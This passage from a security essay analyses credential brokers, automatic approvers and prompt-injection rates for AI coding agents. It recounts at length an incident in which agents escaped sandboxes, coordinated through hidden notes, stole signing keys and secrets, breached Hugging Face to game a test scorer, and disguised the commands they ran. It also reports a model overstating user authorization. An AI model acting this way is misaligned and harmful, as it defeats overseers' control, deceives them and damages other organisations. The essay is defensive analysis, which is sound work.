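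Coverage explains only part of the difference. Among the 160 actions that the classifier did receive, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and wrongly blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones. The error rate should be closer to Anthropic's when a developer makes a specific request, such as "delete test server 3", and closer to Ji and colleagues' when the request is vague, such as "tidy up the servers".

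Anthropic has changed the classifier since then. Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI safety, added artificial attacks to records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which responded mainly by giving the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public. Across the shared attacks and a separate set that Anthropic never saw, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On the unseen set, the new version caught about half of the attacks that the old one had missed, so the improvement wasn't limited to the examples Anthropic had studied. These attacks were openly malicious, though, so the improvement may not extend to vague requests.

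### What the text of a command leaves out

An approver can also be wrong because the request leaves out facts the approver needs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a developer who asks an agent to remove temporary build files and recompile the program. The agent proposes a standard command, but a file in the project determines what that command deletes, so it removes only the temporary files in one project and the source code and its history in another. An approver that sees only the command can't tell which it will do.

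Wu and colleagues built an approver called Caper that runs a command before deciding whether to approve it. Caper saves a copy of the agent's sandbox, runs the command in the original with the network disconnected, and records what happens. Ordinary software reduces the record to a short report of the files changed, the secrets read and the connections attempted. A model compares the report with the user's request. If the model approves, the sandbox keeps the changes and the agent receives the output. Otherwise, Caper restores the saved copy and tells the agent why it rejected the command.

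They tested it on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 tasks in which an ordinary development request can lead to harm. The other has 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a task that uses the same command and a harmless tool.

| Approver | SABER tasks that ended in harm | Hidden-harm tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
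| CARE (fixed rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Auto mode, with a different model as classifier | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

A stricter approver wouldn't have solved the problem, because the model could separate harmful tasks from their harmless twins only when it had the command's observed effects. When Wu and colleagues removed the report from Caper, the same model let harm through in 17.6% of the hidden-harm tasks and blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins. Asking the model to predict the command's effects reduced the harm rate to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the twins.

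The sandbox adds only about half a second to each approved command. The more serious limitation is that Caper can undo changes only inside the sandbox. It can't try out a deployment to the test server and then undo it, so the broker would need a preview from the hosting company, like the comparison of pending changes on Railway's website. Neither benchmark included an attacker who had adapted to Caper.

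### Prompt injection and repeated attempts

A model that approves requests can fall for prompt injection if it reads text written by strangers. Most published measurements of prompt injection cover models that carry out tasks rather than approvers, which have a narrower job and usually read less. These measurements still give some idea of how often a current model follows an instruction it should ignore.

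The security company Gray Swan maintains a benchmark of attacks that have worked against several models. In July, it contained 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios. Anthropic reports that a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time, and that an attacker with fifteen attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time.

If the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of fifteen would succeed is

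1 − (1 − 0.002)¹⁵ ≈ 3.0%.

The chance that at least one attempt succeeds grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts while that chance is small. At a success rate of 0.2% per attempt, it is about 18% over a hundred independent attempts and about 86% over a thousand. An agent that reads public bug reports for a year could easily encounter a thousand attempts.

The published 2.0% is lower than 3.0%, and rounding can't explain the difference, since even a rate of 0.15% would give 2.2%. The figure is probably lower because the attempts aren't independent, with attacks failing every time in some scenarios and succeeding repeatedly in others. Older results show this more clearly. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for one and a hundred attempts, and VentureBeat gives rates for Opus 4.6 operating a computer through the screen.

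| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts, as published | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3.0% |
| Opus 5, coding scenarios | 0.56% | 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) within 200 | 67% |
| Opus 4.5, earlier Gray Swan test | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, screen operation | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | Almost 100% |

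This is only partly reassuring, because the successes are concentrated in a few scenarios. A company whose set-up resembles one of them faces a much higher risk than the average suggests, and nobody can tell from the average which set-ups those are.

Fixed sets of attacks can also make a model look more secure than it is, because developers learn what the known attacks look like, and a model may resist all of them while remaining vulnerable to a new one. When Gray Swan updated its benchmark to 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios, the attack success rates for Opus 5 rose to 0.4% for one attempt and 4.8% for fifteen, according to Anthropic's September results. Some of the rise may be due to a change in the set-up, in which an older model answered some of the requests. Fable 5.1 did better on the new version, at 0.1% and 1.0%.

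Tests of automatic approvers have the same weakness. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside evaluator, to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Opus 5, Fable 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But with all permission checks off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the approver had almost nothing to catch.

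The same test is more informative about Auto-review, the automatic reviewer in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. With full access and no reviewer, 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol. With the reviewer on, 5.83% did (about 42 of 720), so the reviewer stopped somewhat more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI released a new version shortly before Anthropic published these figures, which could change the result. The two products also check different sets of actions. Wu and colleagues note that, in Codex's default sandbox, the reviewer checks only requests that reach outside the agent's workspace.

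Better evidence for auto mode comes from agents that use a web browser. In Anthropic's own test of 129 scenarios, attacks against Mythos 5 succeeded in 29.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with auto mode. The test with auto mode used both the classifier and the separate check on tool results, so the drop can't be attributed to the classifier alone.

In August, a researcher named Rehberger showed that a clean score on a fixed test set guarantees little. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that Rehberger's attacks got past auto mode with Opus 5 in three or four of five runs, depending on the version. Rehberger cautioned that such small samples don't give a general success rate. Even so, a single reliable attack is enough to make the third premise false. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus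 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Agents that approve one another

An agent that approves another agent's requests may not be an independent check. Companies that run several agents may be tempted to use one this way because it is cheap and the two agents look like independent parties. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists this idea as a misconception and says that a subagent, a helper started by the main agent, gives an independent second opinion only under a condition that most readers are unlikely to have met.

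Peters-Gill and colleagues found that each agent in CaMeL mistook the agent above it for its user. If a misled planner tells a helper to delete a server, an approver that sees only the helper's conversation will likewise conclude that the user asked for it.

To fix this, Anthropic runs the classifier at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user said, and the classifier can block the handover. It also reviews the helper's actions before the helper returns its results, in case something misled the helper along the way. But this review only adds a warning, which cannot prevent a deletion or payment the helper has already made.

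The models' own tendencies add to the risk. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorization it can't verify somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does. As an agent, Mythos 5.1 also sometimes overstated what the user had authorized. If it served as both agent and approver, one copy might overstate its permission and the other might accept the claim, without either intending to deceive.

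An agent that reviews its own work is an even weaker approver. Wu and colleagues tested YoloFS, a system that shows an agent a summary of its file changes after each command and lets it reverse them. The agent reversed at least one change in 66 of the 102 hidden-harm tasks. In 33 of the other 36, the harm remained. The agent had the same information about file changes as Caper's approver, but it was reviewing a command it had chosen itself, after the command had run.

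### Making approval harder to win

The most direct defence against persuasion is to keep the planner's arguments from the approver. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations from what the classifier sees so that the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It found that the classifier was worse at spotting actions that went too far when it saw those explanations and the tools' results. But without them, the classifier lacks useful context. If the agent wants to cancel a particular job, for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's name or guessed it. Hiding the arguments also doesn't help when the user's own words are vague, and that vagueness caused most of the misses.

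Hartman's draft hides the agent's reason from the automatic check but shows it to human approvers. That seems backwards for high-risk requests, because the direct evidence of AI's persuasiveness is about its effect on people. A person may need some reason to judge a request, but it would be safer to take it from the user's original instruction than from the agent's account of it.

Structured requests also make an approver harder to persuade, because the approver can compare the operation, branch and destination with what the developer asked for. This works well when the broker knows exactly what the operation does. For a shell command, the approver also needs something like Caper's report, because the command's name and inputs may reveal little about its effects.

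A fixed rule is the safest choice for actions that nobody can reverse. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how three of Anthropic's customers use auto mode. Engineers at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, block the most dangerous commands outright, regardless of how the classifier would judge them. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, doesn't let auto mode approve emails or Slack messages to other people. These companies presumably appear in the article because they like the product, but even they don't leave every decision to the classifier.

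Anthropic has added a category of "hard denies" to auto mode, which includes sending code or secrets to an outside party. The classifier should refuse these actions even if the user asks for them, so a user who wants to go ahead has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The classifier then doesn't have to judge whether the user consented, which it often gets wrong. But it still has to recognise that an action belongs to the category, so a hard deny isn't fully a fixed rule. A broker with no operation for deleting a live server can't delete one, even if nobody recognises what a request would do. The company would then have to use its emergency route when it must delete one.

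People can review the remaining actions, as long as there are few of them. Before auto mode, an engineer at Nuro built a prototype in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person over Slack. Vorwerck reports that with auto mode, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. An engineer at Gusto, a payroll and business software company, still turns auto mode off when working on live systems and checks each call by hand.

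Asking for approval less often won't be enough. Even early in their sessions, before fatigue had built up, Anthropic's testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. The prompt also has to make the danger easier to see. For the deletion request, it could name the server, show that customers are using it and whether a backup exists, and quote the instruction that led to the request. The broker should collect these facts from the hosting company and the original conversation, since a planner that has been misled may get them wrong.

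## Brokers whose software can be broken into

The fourth premise of the argument for structural limits is that the planner can't alter or take over the broker or its rules. But a broker is a program, and most programs have flaws. If the coding agent could exploit one, it might get around the broker's checks by changing the rules or copying the cloud key from its store.

The most detailed public evidence comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report on the July incident in which its agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The agents began by taking over a service that supplied software packages. That service stood between isolated agents and the internet, much as a credential broker stands between an agent and the services it uses.

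### How agents took over a package service

OpenAI trains and tests models in isolated containers. Many tasks need software packages from public registries, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a commercial product, to fetch packages and pass them to the containers. The containers then didn't need a direct internet connection. Many of them logged in to Artifactory with the same credential.

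On 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach. It used the shared credential to leave a note in the package service, asking other agents to upload the file. Starting the next day, other agents found notes like this and added their own. They didn't need a software flaw to do this, because the credential let them store files where other agents could read them.

Two weeks later, agents found a flaw that let them reach the internet through the service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this around then, but agents were still reaching outside addresses the same way in June. On 26 June, agents taking a hacking test combined the shared credential with another flaw to gain administrator rights over the service. They created administrator accounts for themselves and later ran their own code inside the service.

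A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to the test but advised that it could continue. OpenAI discovered how far the agents had got only after their activity made the service unavailable late on 4 July. Over the next two days, it revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt the service. It also stopped giving new workloads the shared credential, blocked the component with the June flaw and restricted the kinds of request agents could make.

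The tests resumed on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, agents used a different flaw in it to reach the internet again. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) cites release notes in which Artifactory's maker, JFrog, credits OpenAI with finding eight flaws. Fixing the June flaw had therefore left several others open. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

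### From the package service into Hugging Face

The agents suspected that Hugging Face had material that would help them pass the test. On 9 July, two of them separately gained full control of the virtual machines that ran their sandboxes. OpenAI's network controls still blocked one agent's direct connection to the internet, so the agent went through the package service instead. The next day, an agent found 14 working tokens belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and shared them on a new message board.

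On 11 July, flaws in Hugging Face's dataset-processing service exposed credentials for its live systems. Agents eventually ran code on 41 of the service's worker machines. Within 13 hours of first running code on one machine, they had administrator access across several clusters (groups of computers managed together). They also downloaded four private code repositories.

For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' records at OpenAI's offices. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, because many of their tasks were impossible to complete honestly. OpenAI says no model had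 ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Of the tasks discussed on the board, 93% were among those 198.

The outside investigators focused on the week from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI asked them to do so, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Information about what happened in May, and again on 19 July, therefore comes largely from OpenAI.

### The theft from OpenAI's secrets store

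On 13 July, agents broke into the package service again and stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. They left the key, with the material needed to use it, in a part of the service that agents could read without logging in. Six days later, agents running a different model found the key and used it to sign themselves a new administrator token, which the service accepted.

These agents then gained full control of a connected cluster and obtained credentials for the service where OpenAI stored its secrets. They read 956 secrets, including the package service's master keys and credentials for the company's security monitoring tool.

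The agents presented valid credentials, and the secrets store released the secrets. OpenAI doesn't describe any flaw in the store. A company that keeps its cloud key in a secrets store has to protect the credentials that open the store at least as carefully as the key.

On 20 July, OpenAI responded by removing 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabling 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. It began rebuilding the cluster, its database and its storage. It cut the containers off from the package service and later removed the service from that environment. By 25 July, it had stopped all training and use of the internal model that had done most of the damage.

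### Which limits held

Several limits worked during the incident, though agents often found a way round them:

| Component | Access within reach | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outbound network controls | A direct internet connection | They refused the agent's connection, but it got out through the package service |
| Temporary credentials for one Hugging Face machine | That machine and the program running on it | They held. Hugging Face's systems refused the agent's requests for wider listings and stored secrets |
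| The shared credential for the package service | Messages between agents, and the starting point for administrator rights | It failed. OpenAI removed it from new workloads |
| The connector secret for Hugging Face's cluster-access tool | A list of about 54 destinations, and administrator-level reading of a cluster | It failed, because one secret covered so much |
| Signing keys at both companies | New tokens that the services accepted as genuine | They failed, because agents could copy them |

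The temporary credentials are the best evidence in the incident for keeping permissions narrow. The agent that held them could run code on a live machine at Hugging Face but couldn't use them to go further. Agents on similar machines did get further, though, because they found other credentials or flaws there.

The worst failures all involved credentials that gave access to many systems. Hugging Face's connector secret let one tool manage access to many clusters, which is a reasonable arrangement for a large company. But anyone who read the secret could also see the layout of the company's whole infrastructure.

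### What carries over to a credential broker

Artifactory is a large, general product, and Wijk and colleagues understand that it isn't explicitly designed to stop users from communicating through it. A broker's designers would expect from the start that some agents will be misled, so they could give each agent its own identity and keep its requests separate from other agents' requests.

The agents were also unusual because OpenAI had told them to hack something and had switched off many of its usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often models attack the systems around that test and found that its production software and instructions could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. The incident therefore doesn't show how often an ordinary coding agent would try to break into its broker.

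The service's position does carry over to a credential broker. The service could reach the internet and the agents couldn't, so a flaw in it let them use its access. That made it a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. A broker has more access to misuse, since it holds the keys as well as the network connection. It also has to accept requests written by agents all day, and any of those requests could exploit a flaw.

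The incident also shows why the broker should record what it actually sent to the hosting company and store that record where the agent can't write. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had made it look in places as if they had run a different command, though all of this was on a small scale. OpenAI found no attempt that had altered the logs its monitors see, but an unaltered log can still mislead if it records only what the agent appeared to run.

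### Why a broker's flaws matter so much

A broker gathers credentials that would otherwise be spread over many machines. Suppose a company runs 200 coding agents, each with the six credentials listed at the beginning, and moves all 1,200 into one broker. Let a be the yearly chance that any one agent exposes its credentials, and b the chance that someone breaks into the broker and takes everything. The expected number of exposed credentials is then

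without a broker: 200 × 6 × a = 1,200a

with a broker: 1,200 × b.

On average, the broker reduces the loss whenever b is smaller than a, which shouldn't be hard to achieve when agents read strangers' text and a specialist team looks after the broker. But with the broker, the company loses nothing for years and then loses every credential at once, instead of losing six at a time and being able to replace them. The agents can also affect b, because each of the 200 can probe the same broker. In July, agents shared what they had learned, so one agent's discovery was soon available to hundreds.

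People broke into credential stores long before agents did. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests other companies' software, reported in January 2023 that an intruder had stolen secrets its customers had stored with it. The data was encrypted, but the intruder also took encryption keys that could unlock it, and CircleCI told all its customers to replace their secrets. In 2022, an intruder copied backups of customers' vaults from the password manager LastPass after compromising the home computer of one of the four engineers with access to the decryption keys. Both intruders got in through an employee's computer, so even flawless software in the store wouldn't have kept them out.

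Models are making software flaws much easier to find. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic gives selected organisations a restricted model for securing important software. After a month, the project had found more than 10,000 possible serious flaws, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos found 10,000 critical vulnerabilities in one month*. Reviewers had confirmed 1,726 as real and 1,094 as serious, but only 97 had a patch. Such lists help defenders only if they can fix the flaws before someone else finds them.

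Older tools may also miss a broker's worst flaws. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with logic bugs, in which a program breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. The June flaw in the package service fits this description, because the service issued an administrator token to a caller who wasn't entitled to one. A broker that approves a request it should refuse would also appear to be working normally.

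### Keeping the trusted part small

The oldest remedy is to reduce the trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the protection to hold. Anderson wanted a reference monitor to be small for this reason. For the coding agent, this base includes the broker's program, rules and secrets store, as well as the operating system underneath, the tools that build and update the broker, and its administrators' computers.

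Every feature in that base may contain a flaw. Artifactory handles packages for many programming languages and lets administrators add their own scripts. The flaw that agents used on 13 July was in its Ruby component. A company can reduce this risk by switching off the package types that its agents don't use, or by replacing the service with a simple store of packages that staff have already checked.

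A credential broker can be much smaller, especially if it offers only a few operations such as "deploy this branch to the test server". But checking requests carefully makes it larger. To tell a deployment from a deletion, the broker has to interpret requests to the hosting company, and it needs similar checks for every other service it protects. Each check adds code that reads material from the agent. Without the checks, the broker is simpler but will attach the cloud key to harmful requests.

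One compromise is to run a small broker for each service, holding only that service's credentials. If the agent exploited a flaw in the code that reads messaging requests, it would get the messaging token but not the cloud key. The company would have more programs to maintain and would still depend on the operating system to keep them apart.

### Proving that a broker works

A formal proof can cover every possible request, including ones nobody has thought of, while testers can try only a limited number. Engineers write a specification, an exact statement of what the program should do, and prove mathematically that the program always meets it. Another program, the proof checker, verifies every step of the proof.

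The best-known example of formally verified software is seL4, an operating system kernel that keeps programs apart and controls their access with capabilities. The proof took 20 person-years for about 8,700 lines of code. Few companies would pay for that much work on a broker, and they would have to redo part of the proof whenever they changed the broker's code.

AI has greatly reduced the cost of formal verification. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude wrote proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof for a complete program on x86, a much more widely used family of processors than the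 one in Anthropic's project. Leip's team works on the compiled program instead of the source code, so the compiler that translates one into the other is no longer part of the trusted computing base.

Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains why it can be safe to let a model write the proof for a broker that is supposed to restrain models. The proof checker is a small program that engineers have verified, and it rejects any invalid proof, so it doesn't matter if the model makes things up. The model could still prove the wrong statement, so people have to read the specification.

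### What a proof doesn't cover

The proofs for the 123 libraries are also weakest as a guide to brokers in their specification. They show that certain test programs finish normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the guarantees apply to 239 entry points into the libraries, for inputs under 64 MB, in a model of one kind of processor and operating system. These guarantees are useful for a broker, which probably relies on many such libraries to read requests, but a program can satisfy them all and still give an administrator token to the wrong caller.

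Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that now that proofs are easier to produce, the hard part is choosing the right specification and assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in saying that experts are still necessary, but their point holds because a proof shows only that software meets a given specification under given assumptions. They also welcome AI-written proofs as a way of finding bugs. Cherny of the Claude Code team got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts that asked Opus 5.5 to describe part of Anthropic's software formally, though this doesn't show that no bugs remain.

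Even an excellent proof assumes things about the world outside the program. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them openly:

- The hardware works as its makers describe, and nobody has tampered with it.
- About 340 lines of low-level code for one processor family are correct, as are about 1,200 lines that start the system.
- Devices that can write directly to memory don't misbehave.
- For the proof that secrets don't leak, nobody can learn them through a channel the model leaves out, such as timing.

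According to the project, checking this short list is far easier than checking the whole program. That helps, but an able attacker would concentrate on the list.

The incident gives some idea of how much a proof could have helped. The judgements below assume that the package service had been proved correct but was run in the same way.

| What went wrong | Would a proof have prevented it? |
|---|---|
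| Agents left messages with the shared credential | No, unless the specification required the service to keep users apart |
| The service gave agents administrator rights in June | Yes, if the specification stated who may have those rights. A proof that it never crashes wouldn't have been enough |
| Agents ran their own code in the service on 13 July | Probably, if the proof covered the component for Ruby packages |
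| Agents reused the stolen signing key on 19 July | No. The service would have accepted a correctly signed token |
| Agents found Hugging Face users' tokens in public | No. The tokens were outside the service |

A proof would therefore have addressed the software's flaws but not how people had set it up. For a credential broker, a proof would also not show whether the company's rules are any good.

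### Splitting the broker and protecting its keys

Splitting the broker, as Hartman's draft does, keeps the cloud key away from an intruder in the part that approves requests. But it makes that part's signing key nearly as valuable as the credentials. In the events of 13 and 19 July, agents that got such a key could make new administrator tokens whenever they liked, so they didn't need to keep a foothold in the package service.

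The company can keep the signing key in a separate device or service that signs approvals but never releases the key. An intruder in the approving part could still request signatures until staff shut them out, but would have no copy of the key to use afterwards or leave for another agent. Staff would still have to cancel any approvals signed during the break-in, which is easier if each one lasts only a few minutes.

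### Layers that fail separately

OpenAI now assumes that agents may take over any single component, so it relies on several controls, all of which an agent would have to defeat. High-risk code runs in virtual machines. One set of network controls applies to each sandbox and another to the whole cluster. Neither a workload nor a compromised service should be able to change its own boundary.

The value of such layers depends on whether they fail independently. If each of two controls fails against one attack in a hundred, and the failures are unrelated, both fail against only one in ten thousand. But if both let traffic through to the same package service, one flaw in that service is enough to bypass both. Something like this happened on 9 July, when the network controls blocked the direct route but left the package service open because the agents needed it. A company should therefore look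 first for the components that every layer has to trust, which will usually include its credential broker.

Controls of a different kind are less likely to fail at the same time. A flaw in a package service, for example, doesn't make a monitor less likely to notice an agent discussing how to exploit that flaw. OpenAI says that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. It also says that, in preliminary tests, its automatic reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions. OpenAI is making both claims in hindsight, and both controls rely on a model's judgement.

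### How fast a company can revoke access

If someone breaks into the broker, the damage depends on how quickly the company notices and revokes the stolen credentials. Hugging Face did fairly well at this, and had revoked the credentials the agents stole before OpenAI asked it to on 20 July, as Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) recounts. The intrusion had spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day.

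On 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03. The agents read the 956 secrets at about 14:43, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. Cutting the agents off within two and a half hours of the alert would have protected those secrets. OpenAI's new target is to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour, and it expects them to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30. An hour is much faster than five and a half, but agents working at the average rate of the Hugging Face campaign could still take about 160 actions in that time.

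Revocation must also cover everything that a stolen secret can produce. If the company replaces a stolen signing key, every token signed with that key stops working at once, including those that legitimate programs are using. Staff may hesitate to do that during the working day, so the company should rehearse the change and make sure its programs can get new tokens automatically.

Revoking credentials doesn't repair the flaw that let the intruder in. OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials on 5 July, and the agents were back on the internet three days later. A company should keep its coding agent away from a compromised broker until it knows how the intruder got in, even though this stops the agent's work.

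An organization can also limit the damage from a break-in beforehand by giving the broker access only to the test server's separate hosting account. An intruder who took full control of the broker could then wreck the test server but couldn't reach the customer database or its backups.
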